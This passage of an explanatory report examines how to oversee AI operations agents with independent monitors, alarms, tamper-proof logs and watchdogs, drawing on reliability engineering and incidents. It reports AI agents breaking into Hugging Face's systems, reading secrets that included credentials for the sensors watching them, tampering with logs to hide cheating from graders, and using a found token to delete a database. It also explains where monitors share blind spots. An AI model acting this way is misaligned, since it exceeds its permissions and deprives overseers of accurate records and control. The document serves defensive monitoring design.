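*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), another OpenAI publication, gives a reason to prefer a closely related monitor. Monitoring an agent by reading its reasoning works only if the reasoning contains the relevant information and the monitor can interpret it. An agent doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4, and a monitor can follow the working only if it can supply that step. A weaker model may be unable to follow a strong agent that skips steps.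 But closely related models can also share mistakes. If both mistakenly take a doubling of requests to mean more customers, the monitor will follow the agent's reasoning easily and find nothing wrong.

A small calculation shows what the dispute depends on. Suppose the newest model misses 10 per cent of ordinary faults but 90 per cent of those that come from a misconception it shares with the agent. An older, less similar model misses 30 per cent of both kinds. (These rates are invented.) If *s* is the share of faults that come from shared misconceptions, the two monitors perform equally well when

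0.10 × (1 − *s*) + 0.90 × *s* = 0.30, which gives *s* = 0.25.

The newest model is the better monitor below a quarter, and the older one is better above that. If the company uses both and they miss faults independently, together they miss only 9 per cent of them at the break-even point. This supports OpenAI's practice of using several monitors more than it supports either side of the argument over which is best.

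A company could measure these rates by giving several monitors the same sessions, from several agents, with faults that people have already confirmed. The results would support the researcher's position if the newest model caught more faults than older ones even in its own work. They would support the objection if the newest model caught a type of fault in other agents' sessions but missed it in its own, or if older models and people kept finding serious cases that it had missed. OpenAI already has several monitors' verdicts on each session, so it could count the severe cases that only an older model caught. That count would still leave out any fault that every monitor missed.

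### Degrees of independence

When one underlying fault disables several safeguards, safety engineers call it a common-cause failure, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines as "multiple failures of components from shared root causes". Something must also carry the shared cause to each component. Shorthill, Bao and colleagues (2022), who study digital control systems, call this the coupling mechanism in *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method*.

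A monitor can differ from the agent in several ways, and each difference removes a different coupling.

| What differs from the agent | Faults it protects against | Faults both may still share |
|---|---|---|
| Context: the same model in a new conversation | Favouritism towards its own action; commitment to an earlier guess | Everything the model does not know |
| Weights: another model from the same developer | Quirks of one training run | Errors from common data or training methods |
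| Training data | Misconceptions learned from particular examples | Mistakes that a hard problem invites from anyone |
| Developer | A mistake in one company's training or policy | Errors in public data that every company uses |
| Source of evidence | Old, missing or selective measurements | Misreading of correct measurements |
| Permissions | An agent that changes or switches off its monitor | Any honest misjudgement |
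| Infrastructure | An outage that stops the agent and the monitor together | Any honest misjudgement |

Differences in weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can matter even when the training method stays the same. When Feng and colleagues trained one small model 20 times, the resulting models reported very different shares of their own failures. A monitor with different weights might therefore catch failures that the agent doesn't report. It would be less useful against Claude's tendency to blame a shortage of capacity if that tendency came from incident reports that both models were trained on.

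OpenAI's older monitors have different weights from the newest one, but they come from the same developer. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini, during training. It tries to avoid such grading because it can teach a model to write reasoning that gets high grades. The company found no clear decline in monitors' ability to read the models' reasoning but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. If such a mistake made the reasoning less informative, it would weaken every monitor that relies on it, old or new.

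For live systems, a monitor's source of evidence may matter more than the choice of model. OpenAI's monitors read the record of what the agent saw and did. If the shop's agent never checked how many different customers were sending requests, that number is not in the record. A monitor could flag that the checkout might be repeating itself, but it could not confirm this without taking its own measurement. A different company's model would have the same problem if it read the same record.

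The last two rows of the table don't depend on the monitor's judgement. Even a perfectly accurate monitor is useless if the agent can edit its settings, or if both run on servers that have just failed. A small fixed script on another company's servers could still raise the alarm in that outage, although it couldn't judge whether a rollback was sensible.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same task

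Software engineers faced a similar question in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are independent, a given pair will both fail on one in a million. Engineers had already used paired programs in the wing-flap controls of the Airbus A310 and in railway signalling in Sweden.

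In 1986 Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

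The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. From each program's own failure rate, Knight and Leveson calculated how often two or more would fail on the same test if the failures were independent. The probability for one test is

1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁,

where *P*₀ is the chance that no program fails and *P*₁ the chance that exactly one does. Their figures imply about 126 joint failures in a million tests. The actual number was 1,255, and on two tests eight programs failed together.

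The students had not copied from one another, since all the shared faults the researchers found in their first analysis involved programs from both universities. Several programmers had made the same mistake in geometry. To test whether three points lie on a line, they checked for an angle of zero at one of the points and forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people into the same error, and that testing tends to remove the unusual faults and leave the common ones. If that is true of operations agents, the faults that survive an agent's own checks will be the ones a similar monitor is most likely to miss.

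Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had acknowledged from the start that the experiment covered only one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience. They concluded that the method may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it never works.

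Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Five coding tools and 23 models produced 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 of them passed the first 200 tests. In the next million tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

Changing the tool did not remove the overlap. In 158 pairs of programs from different tools, both programs had some failures, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual cause was again geometry. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many programs used the circle that passes through all three points, although a smaller circle can sometimes contain them.

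Redundancy still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for one program to 131 for three. Most programs had no failures, so the gain came largely from outvoting a few bad ones. The worst single program failed 10,469 times, and the worst group failed 419 times. A second opinion can therefore protect well against an unusually bad agent, but it does little against a mistake that most agents make.

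### How often models make the same mistake

Studies of language models find a similar overlap on ordinary questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options, this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing among the wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for guessing.

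Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by about two percentage points in the smaller set and seven in the larger. Models with the same basic design also agreed more. But using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors will differ. One pair, from Google and the AI company Writer, gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 per cent of the cases where both were wrong, and the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

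More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues adjusted for company and design. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Simple agreement is misleading here, because two good models agree often just by being right. Goel and colleagues therefore started from an older measure that subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

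(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

If two models are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they do so on 94 per cent instead, the score is (0.94 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67. A score of zero means the models overlap no more than they would by chance. The researchers refined this by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gave to each answer.

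The researchers then had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without access to the correct solutions. Judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen model marked 71 per cent of answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67 per cent of those from a larger Llama model, although the Llama model had scored ten percentage points higher on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

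Kim and colleagues' test of judges partly supports both sides of OpenAI's dispute. Each judge overrated models weaker than itself, particularly those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers right when it would have made the same mistakes. It also underrated models stronger than itself, because it could not recognise correct answers to questions it would have got wrong. An older model monitoring the newest agent would also be judging a stronger model, so it might raise many false alarms.

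These two studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and exam questions are very different from outages. Later studies suggest that the overlap persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average.

### What a panel of judges is worth

If shared errors are common, a panel of models contains fewer opinions than it has members. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many fewer. Nine models from seven families judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli measured the correlation between each pair of judges' errors, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that the two always fail together. The average was 0.391.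 A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes, for *k* judges with average correlation *φ*:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*) = 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

The number of effective votes could never exceed 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6, however many such judges a company added. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely better than its best member's 71.8 per cent, while a simulation of independent judges with the same strengths reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong about 9 per cent of the time. Their task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, which is sometimes a matter of opinion, but Kohli found about two effective votes on other tasks as well.

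Having models debate does not seem to help. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, no debate did better than its strongest participant alone, and the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

These results are for majority votes, but a monitoring team can instead investigate whenever any one monitor raises an alarm, so that a fault is missed only if every monitor misses it. In the study of Colombian law, a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, less often than the best single model at 90.5 per cent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. A vote discards a lone correct answer that a person looking into the disagreement may find. The Swedish railway system worked on this principle and turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed.

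A second monitor also raises more false alarms, and somebody has to look at each one. In the earlier illustration, 1 per cent of changes are faulty and a monitor wrongly flags 5 per cent of sound ones. In a month with 1,000 changes, one monitor raises about 50 false alarms, and two independent monitors together raise about 97.

### What two monitors still miss

The beta-factor method is the usual way to estimate how much protection a second safeguard gives when both can fail together. Nuclear, railway and chemical engineers use it widely. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* explains that the method divides a component's failures into a share, β, that comes from common causes and a remaining share, 1 − β, that is particular to that component.

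As an illustration, suppose the shop's agent makes ten faulty changes a month and a monitor misses 20 per cent of them, leaving two undetected. If a second monitor also misses 20 per cent, and the misses are independent, the probability that both miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. That leaves an average of 0.4 undetected faults a month, or about five a year.

Now suppose that half of each monitor's misses are shared, so β is 0.5. The common part is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and in those cases both monitors miss the fault. Each also has a separate miss rate of 0.1, and these misses coincide with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The total is

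β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)² = 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11,

where *q* is the miss rate of one monitor. About 1.1 faults a month now go unseen, nearly three times as many as the independent calculation promised.

| Share of misses in common (β) | Faults that both monitors miss, per month |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 2.0 |

The second monitor is still worth having at a β of 0.5, since it cuts unseen faults almost by half. A third of the same kind would add little, because it would shrink only the separate part, from 0.01 to 0.001, and leave about 1.0 unseen fault a month. Reducing β from 0.5 to 0.25 would leave about 0.7, so the shop would gain more by changing what its second monitor reads than by buying a third.

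In this example, a β of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44 between the two monitors' misses, which is close to the average of 0.391 that Kohli measured. Kohli's average would leave about 1.0 fault a month. The correlation for his least similar pair of judges, 0.161, would leave about 0.7, and the correlation for his most similar pair, 0.603, would leave about 1.4. Correlations in an operations team would probably differ, but Kohli's figures are better grounded than an assumption of zero.

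A single β can also hide the most dangerous cases. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* distinguishes judges that fail together on everything from judges that fail together on one vulnerable group of cases. Two monitors might share few of their misses on coding errors but nearly all of their misses on misread graphs. The average β would look acceptable even though the shop had almost no protection against misread graphs.

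Industrial engineers often estimate β from a checklist about design and operation, like the one in the safety standard IEC 61508. A company with AI monitors can measure it more directly by planting known faults in a test copy of its system and recording which ones each monitor misses. If each monitor misses 20 of 100 faults and they have four misses in common, the misses look independent. If they have 11 in common, β is 0.5, as in the example.

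This works for common faults of kinds that someone thought to plant. For very rare faults, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently. They were writing about life-critical software, where acceptable failure rates are far lower than in a web shop. Still, an operator worried about one catastrophic deletion in several years will never collect enough examples to measure how often two monitors would both miss it.

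## Sensors and alarms outside the tool

A second model that reads an agent's record has only the measurements the agent chose to take. A short program can instead test the web shop's checkout by trying to buy something every minute. It needs no language model, and its result doesn't depend on what the agent has reported. Engineers used such programs long before they had AI agents, and they have learned that the programs can fail because a sensor or alarm often depends on the system it is watching.

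### Test purchases

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's SRE handbook, defines black-box monitoring as testing a service from outside, as a user would see it. For the shop, a program on another company's servers puts a dummy product in the basket and pays with a test card. The program records whether the purchase succeeded and how long it took, and a run of failures or slow purchases sets off the alarm. The test covers everything between the shop's web address and its order database, so it can catch faults that nobody predicted, as long as they stop people from buying.

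The program has to check that the sale went through. Google warns that a server can return a success code with the wrong content, and that only an end-to-end test will catch this. A thank-you page is therefore weak evidence of a sale. A better test checks that the order is in the warehouse's queue and the payment is in the bank's test account.

How often to test a service depends on how much downtime its target allows. For a target of 99.9 per cent uptime, which allows about nine hours of downtime a year, Google considers more than one or two tests a minute unnecessary. A test every five minutes would be too slow for a 99.99 per cent target, which allows only 13 minutes of downtime a quarter, because an alarm that waits for three failures in a row could take 15 minutes to go off.

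The reason to wait for three failures is that networks lose messages, so a test sometimes fails when the shop is fine. Suppose this happens to 1 per cent of tests. (The rates in this example are invented.) With one test a minute, or 1,440 a day, an alarm on every failure would go off about 14 times a day. A run of three failures starts when one success is followed by three failures, so if the failures are independent, the expected number of false alarms a day is

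1,440 × 0.99 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.0014,

or about one in two years. But the rule also hides partial faults. If a real fault breaks 5 per cent of purchases at random, the same calculation gives

1,440 × 0.95 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.17

alarms a day. The shop would lose one sale in 20 for about six days before the alarm went off.

A repair can also pass the test while some customers still can't pay. If the test program uses only one kind of card, an agent told to stop the alarm might fix payments for that kind and leave another broken. Test purchases also give no advance warning. The payment program's memory could fill for hours before the first purchase failed. Google calls black-box monitoring "fairly useless" for problems that have not happened yet, and relies mostly on measurements from inside its systems, with a small number of outside tests.

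### Measurements from real customers

To catch a partial fault, the shop needs figures from its real customers. Google recommends four measurements for any service: how long requests take, how many arrive, how many fail, and how full the system is. An alarm goes off when one of them crosses a limit. In Anthropic's example, the limit is an error rate above 2 per cent for more than five minutes. With that limit, the fault that broke one purchase in 20, or 5 per cent, would set off the alarm in minutes.

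An average response time can hide slow requests and failures. In Google's example, a service that handles 1,000 requests a second has an average response time of a tenth of a second, yet 1 per cent of requests, or ten every second, could easily take five seconds. Failures can lower the average, because a server that has lost its database may return an error at once. Google therefore counts how many requests fall into each range of response times, and keeps failed requests separate from successful ones.

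The choice of measurement matters too. When the shop's checkout repeats its own requests, traffic rises but completed orders fall. An engineer who saw both figures would doubt a diagnosis of a capacity shortage. Completed orders are less useful at night. If the shop normally gets two orders an hour at 4 a.m., about half of all 20-minute periods will have none even when the checkout is working. A test purchase can reveal a fault at any hour.

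These measurements are independent of the agent only if it cannot change them. An agent that can edit an alarm's limit or restart the program that collects the figures could silence the alarm by mistake while trying to fix something else. Anthropic's on-call agent suggests limits for new services, which is less risky if a person has to accept them. Google is more conservative and avoids what it calls "magic" systems that try to learn limits or find causes automatically. Simple rules miss subtler faults, but an engineer can read one and know when it will trigger an alarm.

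### Records the agent cannot rewrite

Customers' experience shows whether the shop works, but to find out what the agent did, the operator needs a record that the agent can add to but not alter. The best place to record commands is where they arrive. The shop's cloud provider can store each command, with the time and the credential used, in an account that the agent has no permission to edit. Any attempt to delete an entry, or an unexplained gap, should set off an alarm. If the agent leaves a failed test out of its report, the operator can then find the failure in the record.

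In its report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI writes that models under test sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to hide cheating from the automatic grader. The company says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. This is encouraging, although a successful attempt would also be harder to observe.

A log that nobody can alter can still contain false entries. If the agent writes "checkout tested, all well" in it, the entry is still a self-report. The provider's record of commands is better evidence, but it leaves out anything the agent did on its own machine.

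The agent can submit a list of its changes in a fixed format, and a simple program can check for each one in the provider's record.

| The agent's list | The provider's record | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rolled back the payment program | Rollback of the payment program | Match |
| Restarted the checkout | No restart | Alarm: the claimed change did not happen |
| – | Deletion of an old disk | Alarm: the agent did not report a change |

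Comparing the agent's report with the record of changes catches work that the agent left out or made up, but it doesn't catch bad decisions. If an agent rolls back the wrong program and reports this accurately, the report and the record match. The comparison also fails if the agent works under an engineer's login, because the record then doesn't show which of them made a change. The PocketOS agent used a token it had found, so a check of only the changes made under the agent's own login would have missed the deletion. The comparison has to cover every change to the live system, whichever credential was used.

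Such tokens can also serve as bait. OpenAI is adding what it calls deception-based tripwires to its research systems. In the shop, an engineer could leave a fake token in a file the agent can read and set an alarm to go off if anything tries to use it. No legitimate program needs the token, so false alarms should be rare. But an agent that found a real token first would not set off the alarm.

### Heartbeats and watchdog timers

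A test program or a log can stop working without producing an error, and an operator who sees no alarms may assume all is well. The usual protection is a heartbeat, which is a signal sent at regular intervals, combined with a watchdog timer. The timer counts down from, say, three minutes, and each heartbeat resets it. If the heartbeats stop, the timer reaches zero and raises an alarm or restarts the program. This catches a crashed agent, a crashed monitor or a broken network link, even if nobody foresaw the cause.

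A program can keep sending heartbeats after its useful work has stopped. On Linux, a small background program may reset the timer at regular intervals without testing anything else. A more careful design sends the signal only after a set of checks has passed. The shop's test program, for example, could send a heartbeat only after attempting a purchase and storing the result. Some timers also treat a signal that arrives too early as a fault, which can expose a program stuck in a loop.

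The timer has to keep running through whatever stops the program. If it runs on the same server, it will stop when the server does. Engineers who use a software watchdog therefore often back it up with a separate electronic timer in case the watchdog fails. The shop could do something similar by running its timer on another company's servers.

Spacecraft carry a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If the timer runs out, the spacecraft responds as if its receiver has failed, and either tries to restore contact or enters a safe state. An operations agent could use the same kind of timer to stop automatically when it loses contact with its operator.

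### A false repair at two in the morning

The devices are more useful together. Suppose the shop sends its alarms to the agent first and gives it ten minutes before waking the engineer on duty. The times in the table are invented.

| Time | The agent | Outside the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Receives the alarm | A third test purchase in a row fails |
| 02:06 | Rolls back the catalogue program, the latest to change | The cloud provider records the rollback |
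| 02:09 | Finds fewer errors and reports that the checkout is repaired | Test purchases still fail |
| 02:10 | – | The ten minutes run out, and an outside alarm service phones the engineer |
| 02:15 | – | The engineer reads the provider's record and finds the payment program unchanged |
| 02:20 | – | The engineer rolls back the payment program |
| 02:24 | – | A third test purchase in a row succeeds, and the alarm closes |

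The agent has honestly mistaken a drop in errors for a recovery. Errors have fallen because most shoppers have given up. If the agent's report could close the alarm, the engineer would sleep until morning, but in this design only successful purchases can close it.

How the alarm reaches the engineer matters as much as the test that triggers it. The alarm service belongs to another company, and the agent has no login there, so the agent cannot mute the alarm or change the phone number. The service calls the engineer over the phone network, so the alarm does not depend on the shop's chat system. If the engineer does not answer, the service calls a colleague.

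Such an alarm route usually fails for mundane reasons. Someone changes phones and does not update the number, or the shop's subscription lapses. The engineer may answer the call but be unable to log in to the alarm service because its login page depends on the shop's own servers. Such dependences are easy to miss until the servers fail, and large technology companies have missed some too.

### Outages that disabled the tools for handling them

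On 28 February 2017, a team at Amazon Web Services was investigating a slow billing system for S3, the company's storage service. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption*, a team member entered a command at 9:37 a.m. to remove a few servers, but mistyped one of the inputs and removed many more. Two essential parts of S3 then needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 did not work normally again until 1:54 p.m.

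AWS has a public dashboard that shows customers which services are working. For the first two hours of the S3 outage, nearly half its length, staff could not update the status of individual services on the dashboard because the program for doing so depended on S3. They posted on Twitter and in a banner on the dashboard instead. The engineers repairing S3 knew it was down, but customers might have spent those two hours looking for a fault in their own software. AWS has since spread the program across several regions.

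That removes one shared dependence but may leave others. In a summary of a different outage, AWS (2021) explains that a single internal network hosts its monitoring, internal address lookup and permission checks. A fault in that network could therefore make the company's systems harder both to observe and to log in to.

Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021 was worse for the people making the repair. As Facebook (2021) explained the next day, a command issued during routine maintenance was meant only to measure the capacity of the network between its data centres, but it disconnected all of them. The company had an audit tool to stop dangerous commands, but a bug in it let this one through.

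Facebook's smaller sites, which connect users to its data centres, also answer requests for its internet address. If a site loses contact with the data centres, it is set up to withdraw from the internet, because the fault is assumed to be in its own connection. This is sensible when one site has a problem, but in the October 2021 outage every site lost contact at once and withdrew. Nobody could find Facebook's servers, although the machines that held the addresses still worked.

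The engineers trying to repair the network also depended on it. Many of their internal tools stopped working because they looked up addresses in the same way as everyone else. The out-of-band network, a separate connection for reaching equipment when the main one fails, was down as well. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security slowed them down. The company considers that delay acceptable because the same security protects against intruders on ordinary days.

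Facebook does not explain why the out-of-band network failed. Communications of the ACM reports that details of the command, the audit tool and the bug also remain uncertain, and that a company spokesman had nothing to add. Outsiders cannot tell whether testing the audit tool would have exposed the bug. But the audit tool, the repair tools and the out-of-band network all failed on the same day, which is very unlikely if the three were independent.

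No AI agent took part in either outage, but an operator who relies on one also depends on its underlying model being available. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an unusual example from the investigation of the July break-in. Investigators first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open model on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident.

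The shop's engineers can find these dependencies in advance by listing everything the alarm needs to reach a person, such as power, a network, address lookup, a login and a phone. They then mark each item that the shop's live system also needs. If a marked item fails, it could break the shop and the alarm together.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's report, published in August, gives enough dates to show who noticed a problem and when.

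| Date | What somebody noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | A team at OpenAI saw agents reach the internet without permission | Testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents in a cyber evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Another alert followed the failure of an internal service | Staff took the service offline and rebuilt it with restrictions; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
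| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an unidentified AI system | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Staff investigated, with no sign yet of a link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials it had found in its investigation | The companies found that their evidence matched |

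Hugging Face, the victim, detected the break-in first, using its own system, in which a language model helps sort security signals. It announced the break-in three days before the alert that led OpenAI to the cause. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights the moment of discovery, when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

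OpenAI's sensors worked several times before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* goes further, saying that OpenAI knew of the problem in late May. By OpenAI's own account, one team knew, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand the significance of the agents' actions. The company accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which is a weaker admission than The Next Web's headline suggests.

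Before the decision of 27 June, an alert went off, and the people who investigated it connected it to the right evaluation. But that evaluation tested hacking skills, so suspicious activity may have looked like part of the exercise. An outside sensor can detect unusual activity, but a person still has to decide whether it is acceptable.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning and actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this claim after the breach, when it knew what to look for. The monitoring had previously concentrated on the coding agents that staff use and covered research tests much less, so extending it fills a gap. Even if the claim is correct, it covers only the page, not how staff would have responded. The staff who saw the alert in June let the evaluation continue, and others might have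 made the same choice in July.

A separate security tool may not stay outside an agent's control. The last alert came from such a tool at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool's sensors. An agent with those credentials might be able to stop the tool from detecting its activity, so nobody could be sure that the tool was still outside the agents' control.

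### An alarm needs an owner

Someone at OpenAI received each of the early warnings, yet the evaluations continued. Each alarm therefore needs a named owner who must respond within a set time and has the authority to stop the work. If the owner does not respond, the alarm has to pass to someone else.

OpenAI's new rules partly do this. The most severe alerts from its monitors page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, the evaluation kept running unless staff found a reason to stop it. The new rule will interrupt some harmless work, and a team under pressure to finish an experiment may be too quick to call an alert false. OpenAI is also working on ending evaluations automatically when nobody responds.

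Hugging Face made a similar change after attackers moved through its systems over a weekend. A severe signal now pages a responder within minutes on any day. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all fell on a Saturday or Sunday. OpenAI does not blame the weekend for its decisions, but a small company with one engineer on duty should assume that it will have to make some of its hardest decisions on weekends.

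### Testing the monitors

If a monitor has not raised an alarm for months, there may have been no faults to detect, or the monitor may be broken. The operator can find out by planting a fault. An engineer might block payment for the dummy product, make a harmless change and leave it out of the agent's list, or submit a command that the audit tool should refuse. The test should check that the alarm makes someone's phone ring, because an alarm that reaches only a disused chat channel has also failed. OpenAI is adding automatic programs that regularly test its controls.

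It takes many such tests to show that a monitor is reliable. If it misses a share *p* of faults, the chance that it catches *n* planted faults in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

A monitor that misses 14 per cent of faults would still pass 20 tests in a row about one time in 20. To rule out a miss rate of 5 per cent with the same confidence, the shop would need 59 passes in a row, which would take more than a year of weekly tests.

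Drills test the people and the repair tools as well. Facebook runs "storm" exercises, in which it takes a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. These exercises helped engineers bring everything back without a surge in 2021. Individual data centres had reduced their power use by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have put their electrical systems at risk. But the company had never simulated the loss of the whole network between its data centres, so engineers had not learned from a drill that they would lose their repair tools too.

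Sensors and alarms outside the tool take staff time. Google reports that a reliability team of 10 to 12 people usually has one or two whose main job is to build and maintain its monitoring. Alarms also take attention. Google estimates that an engineer can respond with real urgency only a few times a day, and people who get too many pages begin to skim or ignore them.

Google found that more monitoring had made Bigtable, one of its storage systems, harder to oversee. The team based its target on the average performance of an artificial client, which worked much like the shop's test purchases. The slowest 5 per cent of requests dragged the average down and set off so many alarms that engineers, busy sorting through them, often missed the few problems that affected real users. The team temporarily loosened the target and switched off the email alerts, which gave it time to fix the underlying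 faults.

Planted faults add to this load, and engineers who expect drills may mistake a real alarm for a drill. The shop could reduce both problems by checking most planted faults automatically and letting only one a month ring the phone. It should also use the dummy product or a test copy where it can, because a fault planted in the live checkout could spread to customers.

Google advises teams to consider removing alarm rules that they rarely use, which for some teams means less than once a quarter. This keeps a system simple, but it would also make the most important rule for a company like PocketOS a candidate for removal, because an alarm for the deletion of its main database should never go off. The company can justify keeping that rule by testing it regularly with a deliberate deletion in a test copy.

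The program that plants the faults can break too, and so can the timer that monitors it. Each level of monitoring can be simpler than the one below it, since adding another AI model at each level would only add more judgements to check. At the last level, a person switches off the test-purchase program on the first Monday of every month to check that the alarm call comes through.

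## Stops, limits and undo that do not depend on the tool

By the time an engineer responds to an alarm, an agent may have restarted every server or deleted the order database. The web shop therefore also needs safeguards that limit or reverse the agent's actions, whether or not the agent detects its mistake. Nuclear and chemical engineers have built such safeguards for decades, and since 2025 researchers have tested several designs for AI agents that repair software.

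### Choosing a safe state

A fail-safe device goes into a harmless state when it breaks or loses power. In a lift, electricity holds the brake open against a spring, so if the power fails, the spring closes the brake and the lift stops. An aircraft in flight has no such state, because switching off its flight controls would crash it. Its controls have to be fail-operational, meaning they keep working after a fault, perhaps less well.

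The kind of design an operations agent needs depends on its task. Anyone can safely stop it while it is reading logs. But suppose it is moving the shop's orders to a new database, which involves copying the old orders in the background, pointing the checkout at the new database, and then deleting the old database. If someone stops it after the checkout has switched but before the copying has finished, customers can't find some of their orders, and an engineer has to work out how far the agent got.

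An agent may not know whether its command took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when a server carries out a command, such as a wire transfer, but the confirmation gets lost. The agents completed 83.5 per cent of the tasks when the confirmation arrived. When it was lost, they completed only 46.7 per cent of the tasks they had managed before. Agents that sent the command again repeated its effect in 53 per cent of trials, which for a payment means charging the customer twice. The main study used two small open models, so the rates probably overstate the problem for the strongest agents, though the researchers found a similar gap in commercial models.

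The best protection against duplicates was on the server. Three of the twelve held-out tasks used services that could recognise a repeated request by a key attached to it. Agents that sent the keys recovered every time there, with no duplicates. In five tasks where the service had no such protection, every trial in which the agent retried blindly produced a duplicate.

Someone has to choose a safe state for each kind of task before the agent starts, and give another program the means to put the system into that state.

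| Task | Danger if the agent stops halfway | Safe state |
|---|---|---|
| Reading logs | None | Stop at once |
| Releasing a new version gradually | Some customers stay on a faulty version | Send everyone to the old version |
| Moving orders to a new database | Orders are split between two databases | Keep the old database in use until the copy is complete, and do not delete it |
| Refunding a list of customers | A restart pays some of them twice | Hold the remaining refunds until someone has checked the bank's record |
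| Moving traffic away from a failing data centre | The other sites become overloaded | Hold the last share of traffic that they could carry |
| Adding servers during a rush | The shop runs out of capacity | Keep the added servers running |

### Keeping control and protection apart

In a nuclear power station, the control system holds the reactor at the chosen power, and the protection system shuts it down if a measurement passes a limit. Criterion 24 of the US design criteria for nuclear plants (10 CFR 50, Appendix A) requires designers to separate the two. The protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence if any one control component fails, or if any one component that both systems use fails or is out of service. Designers may therefore let the systems share a sensor, but only if the protection system would still meet those requirements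 without it.

The shop would break this rule if it put its limit on deletions in the agent's harness, the program that passes on the agent's commands. A single bug in the harness could both send a wrong command and skip the check meant to stop it.

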